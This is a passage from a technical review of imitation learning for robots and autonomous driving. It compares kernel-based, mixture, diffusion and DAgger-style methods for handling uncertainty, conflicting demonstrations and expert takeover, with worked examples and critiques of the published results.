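variance(x) = (N/λ₂) · [k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + λ₂Σ)⁻¹ k_x],

where μ and Σ hold the averages and variances at the reference points, and λ₁ and λ₂ are settings that the engineer chooses.

The formulas are those of a Gaussian process, except that the measured variability Σ replaces the constant noise and the variance is multiplied by N/λ₂. The method depends on this factor. With N recordings at one state, a Gaussian process has a variance of roughly the noise divided by N, because it measures uncertainty about the average action. Multiplying by N/λ₂ cancels that division, so near the data the KMP's variance is close to the spread of the demonstrations. Far from the data, k_x vanishes and the variance rises to N/λ₂ times the kernel's maximum value.

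The two drivers at x = 0 show the difference. The table uses the same kernel as before, one reference point and λ₂ = 0.01. It compares drivers who disagree (a variance of 1) with drivers who agree apart from a slight wobble (a variance of 0.01):

| State x | Gaussian process, either case | KMP, drivers agree | KMP, drivers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 63 | 64 |
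| 3 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

When the drivers disagree, the KMP's mean is still 0, so the KMP steers toward the lorry even though it detects the spread in their actions. Keeping the two choices separate requires a model that can represent more than one good action.

Silvério and colleagues use the variance to set the robot's stiffness, or how hard it resists being pushed off its path. Their controller minimises the sum of two penalties, one for deviating from the predicted position and one for effort, and the weight on deviation is the inverse of the variance. In one direction, with the unit mass they assume, the stiffness is 1/(√R · s), where R is the weight on effort and s is the predicted standard deviation. With R at 0.01, as in their experiments, demonstrations that varied by 1 cm would give a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and a push of 10 newtons would move the hand by 1 cm. Far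 from any demonstration, their settings give a variance of 500 and a stiffness of about 0.45 newtons per metre, so the arm offers almost no resistance.

A robot can also blend controllers by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance. If the controller for taking a tool has a variance of 1 and the controller for using it has a variance of 500, the first gets 99.8 per cent of the weight.

They tested this on a KUKA robot arm that takes a paint roller from a person and then paints a board, following the position of the person's hand. Seven demonstrations taught the handover and five taught the painting. The handover demonstrations began in different places but ended in the same one, so the arm was soft at first and stiffened as the hand approached. During the handover, the arm used almost exactly the forces from the handover controller. Between the two tasks, both variances were high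 and the arm went limp. It then followed the painting controller. When the researchers queried the model at points up to a metre from the demonstrations, the stiffness fell steadily with distance, and more slowly with a wider kernel.

These results show the intended behaviour, but Silvério and colleagues report no success rate or comparison with another controller on the robot. The variance in unfamiliar states also depends on the chosen settings, since increasing N or lowering λ₂ raises it. Because the controller receives only one number for each direction, it makes the arm less stiff both when demonstrators disagreed and when there were no demonstrations. Silvério and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly separate these cases. They suggest choosing settings that make the variance in unfamiliar states far larger than any variation possible within the robot's reach.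 Reducing stiffness makes the arm safe for someone standing next to it, but a similar loss of control would be dangerous in a car on a bend.

### A Gaussian process built on mixture regression

*Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process* (Jaquier, Ginsbourger and Calinon, 2019) also starts with mixture regression, but it puts the variability of the demonstrations into the prior, whereas a KMP treats that variability as noise on its reference points. The prior mean is the average demonstrated path, and the prior variance reflects how much the demonstrations varied. The method then discards the demonstrations and uses only *via-points*, positions that an engineer wants the robot to pass through, as observations.

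This helps when a task changes. At a via-point, the variance can shrink almost to zero, so the robot tracks the point precisely even where the demonstrations varied a lot. With a KMP, by contrast, the variance at a via-point still depends on the demonstrations. Between via-points, the path returns to the demonstrated shape, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process with a mean of 0 has no such shape to return to.

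Jaquier and colleagues used three demonstrations to teach a Panda robot arm to put a peg in a hollow cylinder. They then lowered the cylinder by 20 cm, put an obstacle in the way and chose via-points for the new path. Both their method and an ordinary Gaussian process avoided the obstacle. Their method brought the peg in from above, as in the demonstrations, and inserted it, while the ordinary Gaussian process took a straight line between the two groups of via-points, reached the cylinder from the side and failed. They note that one more via-point could have fixed this, so the advantage of their method is that it needs less help from an engineer.

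However, it is worse at detecting when a robot is in an unfamiliar state than a KMP or an ordinary Gaussian process that keeps its data. Far from all the demonstrations, one component of the mixture model dominates, so the prior variance equals that component's variance and stops growing with distance.

### Weighting demonstrations by quality

None of these models accounts for the possibility that one of the drivers is bad. *Leveraged Non-Stationary Gaussian Process Regression for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2015) gives each demonstration i a *leverage* γ_i between −1 and 1 and multiplies the kernel by 1 − |γ_i − γ_j|. New states have a leverage of 1, so a demonstration with a leverage of 1 counts as usual, one with 0 has no effect, and one with −1 pushes the prediction away from its action.

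The last case lets a robot learn from examples of what not to do, but it treats the opposite of a bad action as a good one. If the only recording at x = 0 is a bad example of steering +1, the model predicts −0.99 (hard right) with a variance of 0.01, which is very high confidence to draw from one mistake. A bad example whose action is 0, such as failing to brake, doesn't change the mean.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian. With 100 good and 200 bad examples, its collision rate was 5.0 per cent, against 15.8 per cent for an ordinary Gaussian process with 300 good ones. They ran 20 trials per scenario, and the percentages would fit one collision in 20 trials and three in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulations are stronger evidence because they had 100 runs for each number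 of pedestrians. In them, 100 good and 50 bad examples led to fewer collisions than 300 good ones. In the robot test, all the bad examples showed the robot driving straight ahead, and the robot that learned from them spent more time reversing.

In that work, the researchers knew which examples were bad. Choi, Lee and Oh estimate the leverages from unlabelled demonstrations in *Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization*. They replace the multiplier with cos(π(γ_i − γ_j)/2), which is smooth, and look for leverages between 0 and 1 that make the recorded actions most probable. They also penalize every leverage that differs from 1, because they assume bad demonstrations are rare.

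The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose two drivers steer +1 at x = 0 and a third steers −1. Equal leverages make these recordings extremely improbable. Giving the third driver a leverage of 0 raises their probability, because the model then treats that driver as unrelated to the others. But only differences between leverages affect the probability, so it is just as high if the third driver keeps a leverage of 1 and the other two get 0. The penalty makes the method side with the majority. If most of the drivers are reckless, the method will discount the careful one. If there are only two drivers, it has no basis for choosing between them.

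Choi and colleagues tested this on 50 short simulated journeys, replacing some with journeys that were optimal for a different reward. Even when only 5 per cent were replaced, the method earned more reward than the alternatives. It was worse at identifying the replacements than at finding faulty readings in a simpler sensor task, because journeys with different goals can look alike for part of the way. Choi, Lee and Oh (2019), in *Robust Learning from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, applied the approach to data from three driving modes and reported that it improved on earlier methods in safety and driving quality. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used a neural network to assign leverages and found that higher-scoring demonstrations tended to get higher leverages.

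### Asking the expert in unfamiliar states

A learner can also use a kernel to decide when to ask the expert for help. Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, designed a method for this to address two problems they saw in DAgger, which collects the expert's answers in states that the learner's own policy reaches. First, the expert must answer at every step, which takes a lot of effort. Second, the expert's actions go into the dataset but never control the robot, so a poor early policy can do damage.

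Their method measures the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the current state s and a dataset of n states:

MMD(s) = [k(s, s) − (2/n) Σ k(s, s′) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(s′, s″)]^½,

where s′ and s″ run over the dataset. The second term is large when s resembles the recorded states, and the third measures how much they resemble each other. If all the recorded states are at x = 0 and the kernel has width 1, the MMD is 0 at x = 0, 0.89 at x = 1 and 1.41 at x = 3.

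Training produces a series of datasets, each with its own policy. At every step, the robot does the following:

1. It finds the dataset with the lowest MMD to the current state and selects the policy trained on it.
2. If that MMD is at most a threshold α, it follows the policy without asking.
3. If the MMD is above α, it asks the expert. When the expert's action differs from the policy's by more than a second threshold, the robot takes the expert's action and stores it. Otherwise it takes its own.

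After each round, the method trains a new policy on the stored corrections alone. Setting α to 0 makes the expert check almost every step, which suits a task such as surgery. With a higher α, the expert checks fewer steps, but nobody corrects the policy's mistakes in states that look familiar.

Kim and Pineau prove that the loss grows only linearly with the horizon, as it does for DAgger. The proof assumes that the expert's interventions affect the robot's path less and less as training continues, and that the latest policy is the best so far, but neither assumption is certain to hold in practice.

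In a simulated car that had to speed up from 2 to 7 metres per second and hold that speed, Kim and Pineau's method came close to the expert's reward after one round. DAgger did worse, and explored speeds above 16 metres per second. But their method also used several policies, while DAgger used one, and they acknowledge that a single decision tree may have been too simple for the whole task. So the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the MMD. They also report that a mobile robot using their method learned to drive through a crowd from significantly fewer demonstrations than DAgger needed.

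Unlike in the simple example, the MMD can fail to separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones when a dataset is varied, because it compares a state with the average of the dataset, not with the nearest recorded state. Suppose a dataset contains 100 states, no two of them similar. A state that is in the dataset has an MMD of 0.995, and one unlike anything in it has an MMD of 1.005. Kim and Pineau's thresholds in the car test were between 0.1 and 0.5, so a robot using them would ask for help in both states. A Gaussian process would separate the two easily, with variances of 0.01 and 1.00. Keeping a separate dataset for each round helps only if each dataset covers a small region.

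Kim and Park (2018), in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, instead use kernels to train the policy so that its distribution of states and actions matches the expert's. This is closer to the aim of GAIL than to that of a warning system.

### Kernels in current robots

Researchers still use KMPs where a person and a robot share control. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (Mühlbauer, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes *virtual fixtures*, which are forces that guide an operator's hand through a task. In one fixture, each KMP learns a motion for part of the workspace, and the motion with the lowest variance has the most influence. Another policy, with a constant variance, pulls the arm towards the nearest demonstrated position and takes over when all the learned motions are uncertain. This response is more active than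 going limp, but it works only if engineers set the constant variance above the KMPs' variances near the demonstrations.

Mühlbauer and colleagues compared KMPs with Gaussian processes on two motions that together carried an object from right to left. The five demonstrations of the first motion spread out towards the middle, while the four of the second stayed close together. With Gaussian processes, the arm stopped at the end of the first motion until the operator pushed it on, because velocity errors at the edges of the data made the two models pull against each other. With KMPs, the arm moved smoothly from the first motion to the second. Raising the noise setting might have smoothed the arm's motion with Gaussian processes, but everywhere, not just where the demonstrations varied.

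The kernel also caused problems when it compared full poses, meaning position and orientation together. If the operator twisted the robot's hand, the pose looked unfamiliar even in a familiar position, so the policy that returns the robot to the data took over and the task stopped advancing. The fix was to have the part of the model that controls movement through space compare only positions.

### Cost, width and images

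An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with a row and a column for every recorded state. With standard methods, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the data makes it eight times as long. If the delivery car's twenty drives last ten minutes each and record ten frames per second, the matrix has 120,000 rows and takes up about 115 gigabytes. Most robotics methods avoid this by shrinking the data. Silvério and colleagues used 500 reference points, and Mühlbauer and colleagues kept one point every 5 cm. *Task-Adaptive Robot Learning from Demonstration with Gaussian Process Models under Replication* (Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues, 2020) reduces computation when people repeat a demonstration under identical conditions. *Scalable Robust Learning from Demonstration with Leveraged Deep Neural Networks* (Choi, Lee and Oh) replaces the Gaussian process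 with a neural network for large datasets of mixed quality.

Jaquier and colleagues expected their method to be faster than an ordinary Gaussian process because it uses only a few via-points. But in their measurements, with unoptimised code, it took 13 milliseconds per prediction and the ordinary process took 4.

The choice of kernel is a harder problem, because it determines what counts as unfamiliar. In the example with one demonstration at x = 0, the variance at x = 1 is 0.64 with a kernel width of 1, 0.11 with a width of 3, and 1.00 with a width of one third. The same state can look familiar, doubtful or completely new depending on the width, which the engineer chose or fitted to a handful of demonstrations.

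For images, there may be no kernel width that works. Suppose a camera image has 640 × 480 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pedestrian changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each, which gives a squared distance of 250 from the image of the empty road. A cloud that dims every pixel by 0.05 gives a squared distance of 768. A Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels would rate the cloud as less familiar than the pedestrian, so any threshold that caught the pedestrian would also stop the car for the cloud. Mühlbauer and colleagues' vision-based fixture uses an object detector that supplies its own uncertainty, rather than comparing images with a kernel. Engineers could also compress each image into a few features and apply the kernel to those, but the kernel would then miss anything unfamiliar that the features leave out.

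## When demonstrators contradict each other

When half the delivery car's drivers pass the parked lorry on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1), training on squared error pushes the policy towards steering straight ahead (0), into the lorry. Steering straight gives an average squared error of 1. Always going left gives an average of 2, because it matches half the drivers exactly but misses the others by 2, a squared error of 4. More drives with the same split would not change these averages.

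Drivers may disagree because both routes are equally good, in which case the policy should pick one and keep to it. They may also disagree because some of them made slips. If slips are equally common in each direction, averaging many recordings removes them, and Bayesian IRL allows for them through the parameter c. Or some drivers may be bad. If a quarter of them cut a corner, averaging moves the car a quarter of the way towards the kerb, so someone has to find and discount those recordings. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, similarly distinguish noisy inputs from poor examples, such as overshooting the goal.

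These remedies conflict. Averaging the demonstrated actions is right when the differences are slips, but it is disastrous at the lorry. Picking the most common action avoids that problem but copies the bad drivers wherever they are in the majority.

### Deleting one side of a conflict

Valletta, Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2021), in *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation*, deal with equally good alternatives by finding the conflicts and deleting all but one choice. They train a network to predict both an average action f(s) and a variance v(s) for each state. For one action dimension, the loss for a recorded action a is

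(a − f(s))² / 2v(s) + ½ ln v(s).

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. Their sum is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, which is 1 in front of the lorry and 0.01 on a bend where the drivers typically differ from their average by 0.1. The network therefore predicts a high variance where the drivers disagree, unlike a Gaussian process with fixed noise, whose variance does not depend on whether they agree.

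The method then edits the data:

1. It selects the recorded points whose estimated variance is above a threshold, and groups neighbouring points into clusters.
2. In each cluster, it estimates how densely the actions are distributed and finds the most common one.
3. It deletes every point in the cluster whose action is more than a set distance from that choice, and retrains the policy on the rest.

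Recordings of the rejected route beyond the cluster stay in the data, so the robot still has examples to follow if something pushes it to that side.

Valletta and colleagues tested this on a KUKA robot arm moving across a table. A person recorded the demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The state was the hand's position, and the action was its velocity. With one obstacle and ten demonstrations, plain cloning reached the goal in 60 per cent of 20 trials. In most failures, opposite velocities cancelled out and the arm slowed down or stopped, rather than hitting the obstacle. With two obstacles and eight demonstrations, the arm hit an obstacle in every trial. After the deletions, it succeeded in all 20 trials of each task. That is a large improvement, although an arm with a true success rate of 86 per cent could still plausibly succeed 20 times out of 20.

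Valletta and colleagues compared the method only with cloning on the unedited data. They set the thresholds by looking at plots, which is easy with a two-dimensional state but, as they acknowledge, may be impossible with many dimensions. The method also treats each cluster separately, so if it split the approach to one lorry into two clusters, it could choose left in the first and right in the second.

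A more basic limit is that the method assumes all the choices are equally good. Keeping the most common action is as good a rule as any if that is true, but otherwise it favours whatever most people did, even if another choice was better. The method can also mistake slips for deliberate choices. If drivers' actions are spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73 around a correct action of 0, their variance is 1, the same as for the drivers at the lorry. The method would keep the most common action and delete the others, when it should have averaged them all.

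### Separating noise from disagreement

A *mixture density network* can distinguish these two cases. For each state, it predicts several Gaussian distributions, each with a mean μ_k, a variance σ_k² and a weight π_k, where the weights sum to 1. The policy can use the mean of the component with the highest weight as its action, so it steers round the lorry, whereas the average of the drivers' actions would hit it.

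Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, split the total variance of such a mixture into two parts:

total variance = Σ π_k σ_k² + Σ π_k (μ_k − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the spread within components, and the second is the spread between their means. For two kinds of disagreement, an ideal fit gives:

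| Recorded actions | Spread within components | Spread between means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half near +1 and half near −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| All aimed at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Fitted networks don't always separate noise from contradiction cleanly, because a network with spare components can divide one broad cluster of data among several of them. Choi and colleagues used ten components on synthetic data. Heavy noise always raised the spread within components, and in some places it also raised the spread between their means. Training on two contradictory functions, f and −f, raised only the spread between means. In a region with no data, both spreads were high.

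Choi and colleagues interpret the spread between means as epistemic uncertainty and use it to decide when a car should stop relying on its policy. But the spread at the lorry is 1.00 after twenty drives and would still be 1.00 after twenty thousand, so it is aleatoric by the usual definition. Before introducing the method, they say themselves that aleatoric uncertainty should be high and epistemic uncertainty low when a driver could reasonably steer either way round a car in front. A high spread between means is therefore not enough to show that epistemic uncertainty is high.

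Using both parts should work better, since in the synthetic tests a low spread within components distinguished contradictory choices from missing data. However, the training loss depends only on the network's outputs at recorded states, so training does not ensure that either spread is high elsewhere. The empty region stood out more clearly when Choi and colleagues increased the weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. This may be partly because the network computes each variance as five times a sigmoid, and strong weight decay tends to pull the sigmoid's input towards zero, where the variance is 2.5. A different design might give no warning in an unfamiliar state.

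### Handing over to a cautious driver

Choi and colleagues tested the method by placing a simulated car among recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The policy received the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in three lanes, plus the car's offset from the lane centre, and chose a heading. When the logarithm of the spread between means rose above −2, a rule-based controller took over and kept the car in its lane.

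| Controller | Collisions, all traffic | Collisions, lighter traffic | Time, all traffic | Lane changes, all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, squared error | 28.3% | 41.9% | 17.4 s | 2.05 |
| One Gaussian | 15.1% | 25.6% | 17.2 s | 1.38 |
| Ten Gaussians, no handover | 7.5% | 3.5% | 16.4 s | 1.67 |
| Ten Gaussians, handover on spread between means | 0% | 0% | 15.8 s | 1.62 |
| Ten Gaussians, handover on spread within components | 0% | 1.2% | 17.5 s | 0.09 |
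| Rule-based controller alone | 0% | 1.2% | 18.5 s | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from representing several actions. The percentages are consistent with 53 runs in full traffic and 86 in lighter traffic, so adding the uncertainty-triggered handover prevented four collisions in one test and three in the other. Either difference alone could easily be due to chance, but the combined result of seven collisions against none is more convincing. The comparison is also slightly uneven. Every learned policy had an emergency handover for when the car in front was too close, but the threshold was 1.5 metres for the main method and 2.5 metres for the versions without an uncertainty trigger.

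The car kept overtaking when it handed over control based on the spread between means, but drove almost like the rule-based controller when it handed over based on the spread within components. This supports using the spread between means as the trigger for this task, but doesn't show that it measures lack of knowledge. A program generated all the demonstrations by pursuing a learned reward, and the researchers removed any that ended in a collision, so the data contained none of the disagreement between human drivers needed to test this. The spread of 1.00 at the lorry has a logarithm of 0, well above the threshold of −2, so a car using that threshold there would give up overtaking even though it had learned two good ways to do it.

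### Policies that keep several choices open

Diffusion policies represent alternatives without a fixed number of Gaussians. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded action sequences, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy sequence and the robot's observations. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

Training still minimises a squared error, but the noisy action is now an input, and it makes one route more likely than the other. For actions of +1 and −1 that are equally common, with added noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the original action from a noisy value z is tanh(z/σ²). At z = 0.5, the estimate is 0.12 when σ is 2, close to the harmful average of 0, and 0.96 when σ is 0.5, close to the demonstrated action of +1. As the noise falls, the policy settles on one of the routes, depending on the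 random starting point. Flow-matching policies learn a velocity that carries random starting points to actions, so they can also send different starting points to different routes.

Generating a whole sequence of actions matters because a policy that chose a side separately at each step might steer left, then right, then left again, and still hit the lorry.

A common test of this ability is Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. *PRISM* (2026) varies where the robot starts along the top edge of the T. Near the corners, most demonstrations push in one direction, but near the centre they split between left and right. A policy that has learned the demonstrators' choices should therefore be consistent near the corners and varied near the centre. A policy capable of this may still not learn to do it. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion training can suppress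 or lose some of the demonstrated choices even when the data are balanced. It also notes that Consistency Policy, a faster alternative, showed less variety on Push-T after distillation, which trains a quicker model to reproduce a slower one.

A policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly still reproduces bad choices as often as the demonstrators made them. If one driver in ten clips the kerb at a corner, the policy will clip it about one time in ten. On a route with ten such corners, 65 per cent of trips would include at least one clipped kerb if the choices are independent. The training objective does not mark these actions as worse than the alternatives. Plain averaging would take the car a tenth of the way towards the kerb every time, which might do no harm. A policy with several modes may therefore be more dangerous than averaging at the corner, even though it is safer at the lorry.

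### Random mistakes

If mistakes are random, good actions should cluster together more than mistakes do. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use this difference to reduce the influence of mistakes without labels or practice runs. They assume that the demonstrator follows the best policy except at random moments, which are equally common in every state.

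Their method first clones the data as usual. It then trains a new policy by maximising the average of

π_old(a|s) · log π(a|s),

so each recorded action counts in proportion to the probability that the previous policy gave it. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers turn left at a junction and 30 per cent turn right by mistake. The first policy turns left 70 per cent of the time, the second 84 per cent and the fifth 99 per cent. An even split, however, remains even. With the Gaussian policies used for continuous actions, drivers split evenly between +1 and −1 all get the same weight, so the car goes on steering into the lorry.

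Sasaki and Yamashina trained five policies in each of five rounds and averaged them, which takes about 25 times as much computation as plain cloning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, their method averaged 0.75 across four simulated bodies. A single cloned policy scored 0.20 and five cloned policies averaged together scored 0.44, so part of the gain came from using several policies. The method's scores ranged from 0.36 for a two-legged walker to 1.06 for a running cheetah.

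In another test, the error rate in the demonstrations ranged from 5 to 100 per cent, and just over half of the recorded actions came from the random policy. The method still matched the expert on all three tasks. The good actions formed a peak, even though they were not in the majority, while the mistakes were spread evenly. The method did worse when every mistake was the same action, doing nothing. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that it will learn the wrong behaviour if mistakes form the main peak. They leave to future work mistakes that depend on the state, though these are common in practice. Drivers, for example, make more errors at difficult junctions.

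Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair faulty recordings. Their method needs no labels, but it assumes that noise corrupts states and actions independently and that at least half the data are clean. It scores how unusual each state and each action is compared with similar ones, and treats the less unusual half of each as clean. It then trains diffusion models on the state-action pairs in which both parts count as clean. If only the action looks corrupted, one model restores it using the state, and if only the state looks corrupted, another restores it using the action. The method discards pairs in which both look corrupted.

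A simulated arm picked up an object and moved it to its target in 44 per cent of attempts after plain cloning and 91 per cent after restoration, with noise in a fifth of the states and a fifth of the actions. Sasaki and Yamashina's method reached 53 per cent on the same data. Restoration helped much less when a robot hand rotated a block, raising the success rate from 46 to 52 per cent. With uniform noise in the picking task, restoration did no better than cloning (72 against 75 per cent), because evenly spread errors don't stand out. Results also depend on how much of the data is treated as reliable, and reducing that share from 50 to 40 per cent cut restoration's success rate in the picking task from 91 to 33 per cent.

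A policy can do worse if it represents noisy data too faithfully. On the same task, a diffusion policy trained on the noisy recordings succeeded in only 26 per cent of attempts, well below plain cloning. When trained on the restored recordings, it succeeded in 97 per cent and did better than cloning. This is one simulated task, but it suggests that noisy recordings need cleaning before a more expressive policy is worth using.

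Chen and colleagues say that their method does not correct demonstrations that are poor but uncorrupted. It judges states and actions separately, so if a driver turns right at a junction where everyone else turns left, neither the junction nor the right turn looks unusual.

### Bad demonstrations need a score

Identifying a bad demonstrator requires some evidence about what counts as good. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that estimating a demonstrator's skill without any quality labels is an ill-posed problem, because equally skilled people can do a task very differently. Their method learns from demonstrations that people have labelled good, okay or bad, then scores new ones and keeps the best. It doesn't assume that most demonstrations are good or that mistakes are random.

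In a simulated task of fitting a square nut, half of the 300 demonstrations had labels. When the unlabelled half came from the same people as the labelled half, choosing demonstrations by this method gave a success rate of 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for random selection. When it came from new people, the rates were 44 and 20 per cent. Perfect selection would have given 66 per cent with the same people and 46 per cent with new people, so better scoring could have added little. But the method accepts or rejects whole demonstrations, and Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that a poor one may contain useful parts.

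*LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) scores every recorded point in the demonstrations. The score can be continuous, such as a measure of smoothness, or a simple penalty, such as one for a car leaving the track. The method fits a Gaussian mixture to the robot's pose, its progress through the task and its recent score. It then uses the mixture to find the pose associated with a high score at each stage, which combines the best parts of several imperfect demonstrations. Where every demonstration was poor, it connects the nearest good stretches with a straight line, and the robot slows down and turns on a light to request a correction.

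In a driving game, all 15 human demonstrations left the track somewhere, so a method that labelled each one a success or a failure had no successes to copy. It did worse than the demonstrators. Using local scores significantly reduced the time off the track compared with ignoring them. On a real robot that had to trace a pipe without losing contact, local scores improved performance by up to 27 per cent. LOPAL, which uses local scores, did better in all six comparisons on the robot, but there were only six, each with a set of four demonstrations. The reported p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with six pairs.

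Heidersberger and colleagues point out that common methods measure uncertainty about which action to choose, which may differ from uncertainty about which action works best. Their scores address the latter but can leave the choice between actions unresolved. If neither route round the lorry incurs a penalty, both get the top score, and the mixture's prediction averages them into a path through the lorry. Deleting one of the two routes first, as Valletta and colleagues do, would avoid this.

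## Dropout and ensembles for deciding when the expert should take over

Cleaning and weighting recordings cannot show a policy how to recover from a state that no demonstrator reached. To get that data, someone has to let the policy make mistakes and then label the actions that would correct them. The DAgger algorithm does this systematically, and several later methods are designed to do it without crashing the car.

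### Acting, labelling and retraining

Researchers call the policy in training the *novice* and the person or controller it learns from the *expert*. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, repeats three steps:

1. The novice acts, possibly sharing control with the expert.
2. The expert labels every state along the way with the right action for it.
3. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new novice on the whole set.

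In round i, the expert controls each step with probability β_i. In the simplest version, the expert controls the whole first round and the novice controls every later round.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person labelling the steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. A cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how many expert laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policy also got stuck at first, but it learned how to get free after the expert labelled those situations.

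The guarantee uses the quantity u from earlier, the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the trained policies loses at most uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error any single policy in the class could achieve over all the states visited in training. The guarantee does not cover the runs that produced the training data.

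Those runs would be unsafe with a real car, which can't be put back on the road after a crash the way the game puts a fallen kart back on the track. Setting β_i to 0.5^(i−1) hands over control more gradually, but the novice still takes, on average, half the steps in the second round and three-quarters in the third. The choice of who drives is also random at each step, so a barely trained novice may be in control at the most dangerous moment.

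### Comparing the novice with the expert

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which replaces the random choice between expert and novice with a rule. The novice drives when the squared difference between its action and the expert's is at most a threshold τ. Checking this directly would require asking the expert at every step, so they train a second network to predict from the camera image whether the difference is within τ. If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and only these states are labeled and added to the training data.

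In a racing simulator with a rule-based controller as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger, and its policy completed more laps without a crash and damaged the car less. The protection depends on the accuracy of the second network's predictions, though Zhang and Cho argue that this network's task is easier than driving, since it may only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. Their measure of the difference between novice and expert left out braking, so a novice that steered correctly but failed to brake for a queue of traffic would still be classed as safe.

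The papers on DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger use a simplified form of SafeDAgger, called SafeDAgger*, as a baseline. It drops the second network and compares the novice with the expert directly at every step. This removes the network's prediction errors but requires an expert label at every step, which SafeDAgger was designed to avoid, so results for one version don't apply to the other.

### DropoutDAgger

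A network trained with *dropout* has random units switched off during training. If they keep switching off afterwards, the same input produces a slightly different action each time, and the spread of these actions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, run the novice N times on the current state and calculate

p̂ = (number of sampled actions within τ of the expert's action) / N.

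If p̂ is at least p, the novice acts, using the average of its samples. Otherwise the expert acts.

Suppose the expert steers 0.10, and τ is 0.3 and p is 0.6, as in the paper's experiments. Ten samples from the novice are −0.6, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Only four lie between −0.2 and 0.4, so p̂ is 0.4, which is below p, and the expert keeps control. The average of the samples is 0.35, which is within 0.3 of the expert's action, so SafeDAgger* with the same τ would have given the novice control.

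Ten samples give a rough estimate. If half of all possible samples lay within τ, at least six out of ten would fall within it 38 per cent of the time, and the novice would wrongly get control. More samples reduce this error but take more computation at every step.

Menda and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on a simulated car that had to find its way out of a room, averaging each result over 50 episodes. They measured safety as the average total reward when expert and novice share control. They call an algorithm safe if this reward matches that of behavioural cloning, where the expert takes every action during data collection.

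| Test | Combined reward with DropoutDAgger | Combined reward with SafeDAgger* | Novice's learning with DropoutDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Expert's level | Reduced | Similar to other DAgger variants |
| HalfCheetah, novice's observations noisy | Expert's level | Reduced | Similar, but all methods did worse |
| Car with noisy distance sensor | Expert's level | Expert's level | Best |

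Plain DAgger lost reward in both HalfCheetah tests. A grid search set the limit τ at 0.6 for SafeDAgger* and 0.3 for DropoutDAgger, so some of DropoutDAgger's advantage may come from its tighter limit. The noise settings for the car look like a misprint. Taken literally, they would make an obstacle 50 metres away register as either 0 or the maximum of 100 metres more than 90% of the time.

Reward is a weak measure of safety because the average can be high even if the agent occasionally crashes. In HalfCheetah, the agent earns reward for distance covered, and there are no forbidden states.

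### What a separate test of doubt adds

When the novice's action is close to the expert's, letting the novice act for one step changes little. But SafeDAgger* uses the same threshold τ for "close" everywhere, so any value of τ will be too strict on a wide road or too loose beside a canal.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, would ideally tighten the limit near danger, but their novice has no way to measure how near danger is. They assume instead that experts keep a margin from dangerous states, so that unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. Their novice is an *ensemble* of networks that start from different random weights and train for the same task. It acts only if it passes two tests:

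- *Discrepancy*: the squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's is at most τ.
- *Doubt*: the variance of the members' actions is at most χ.

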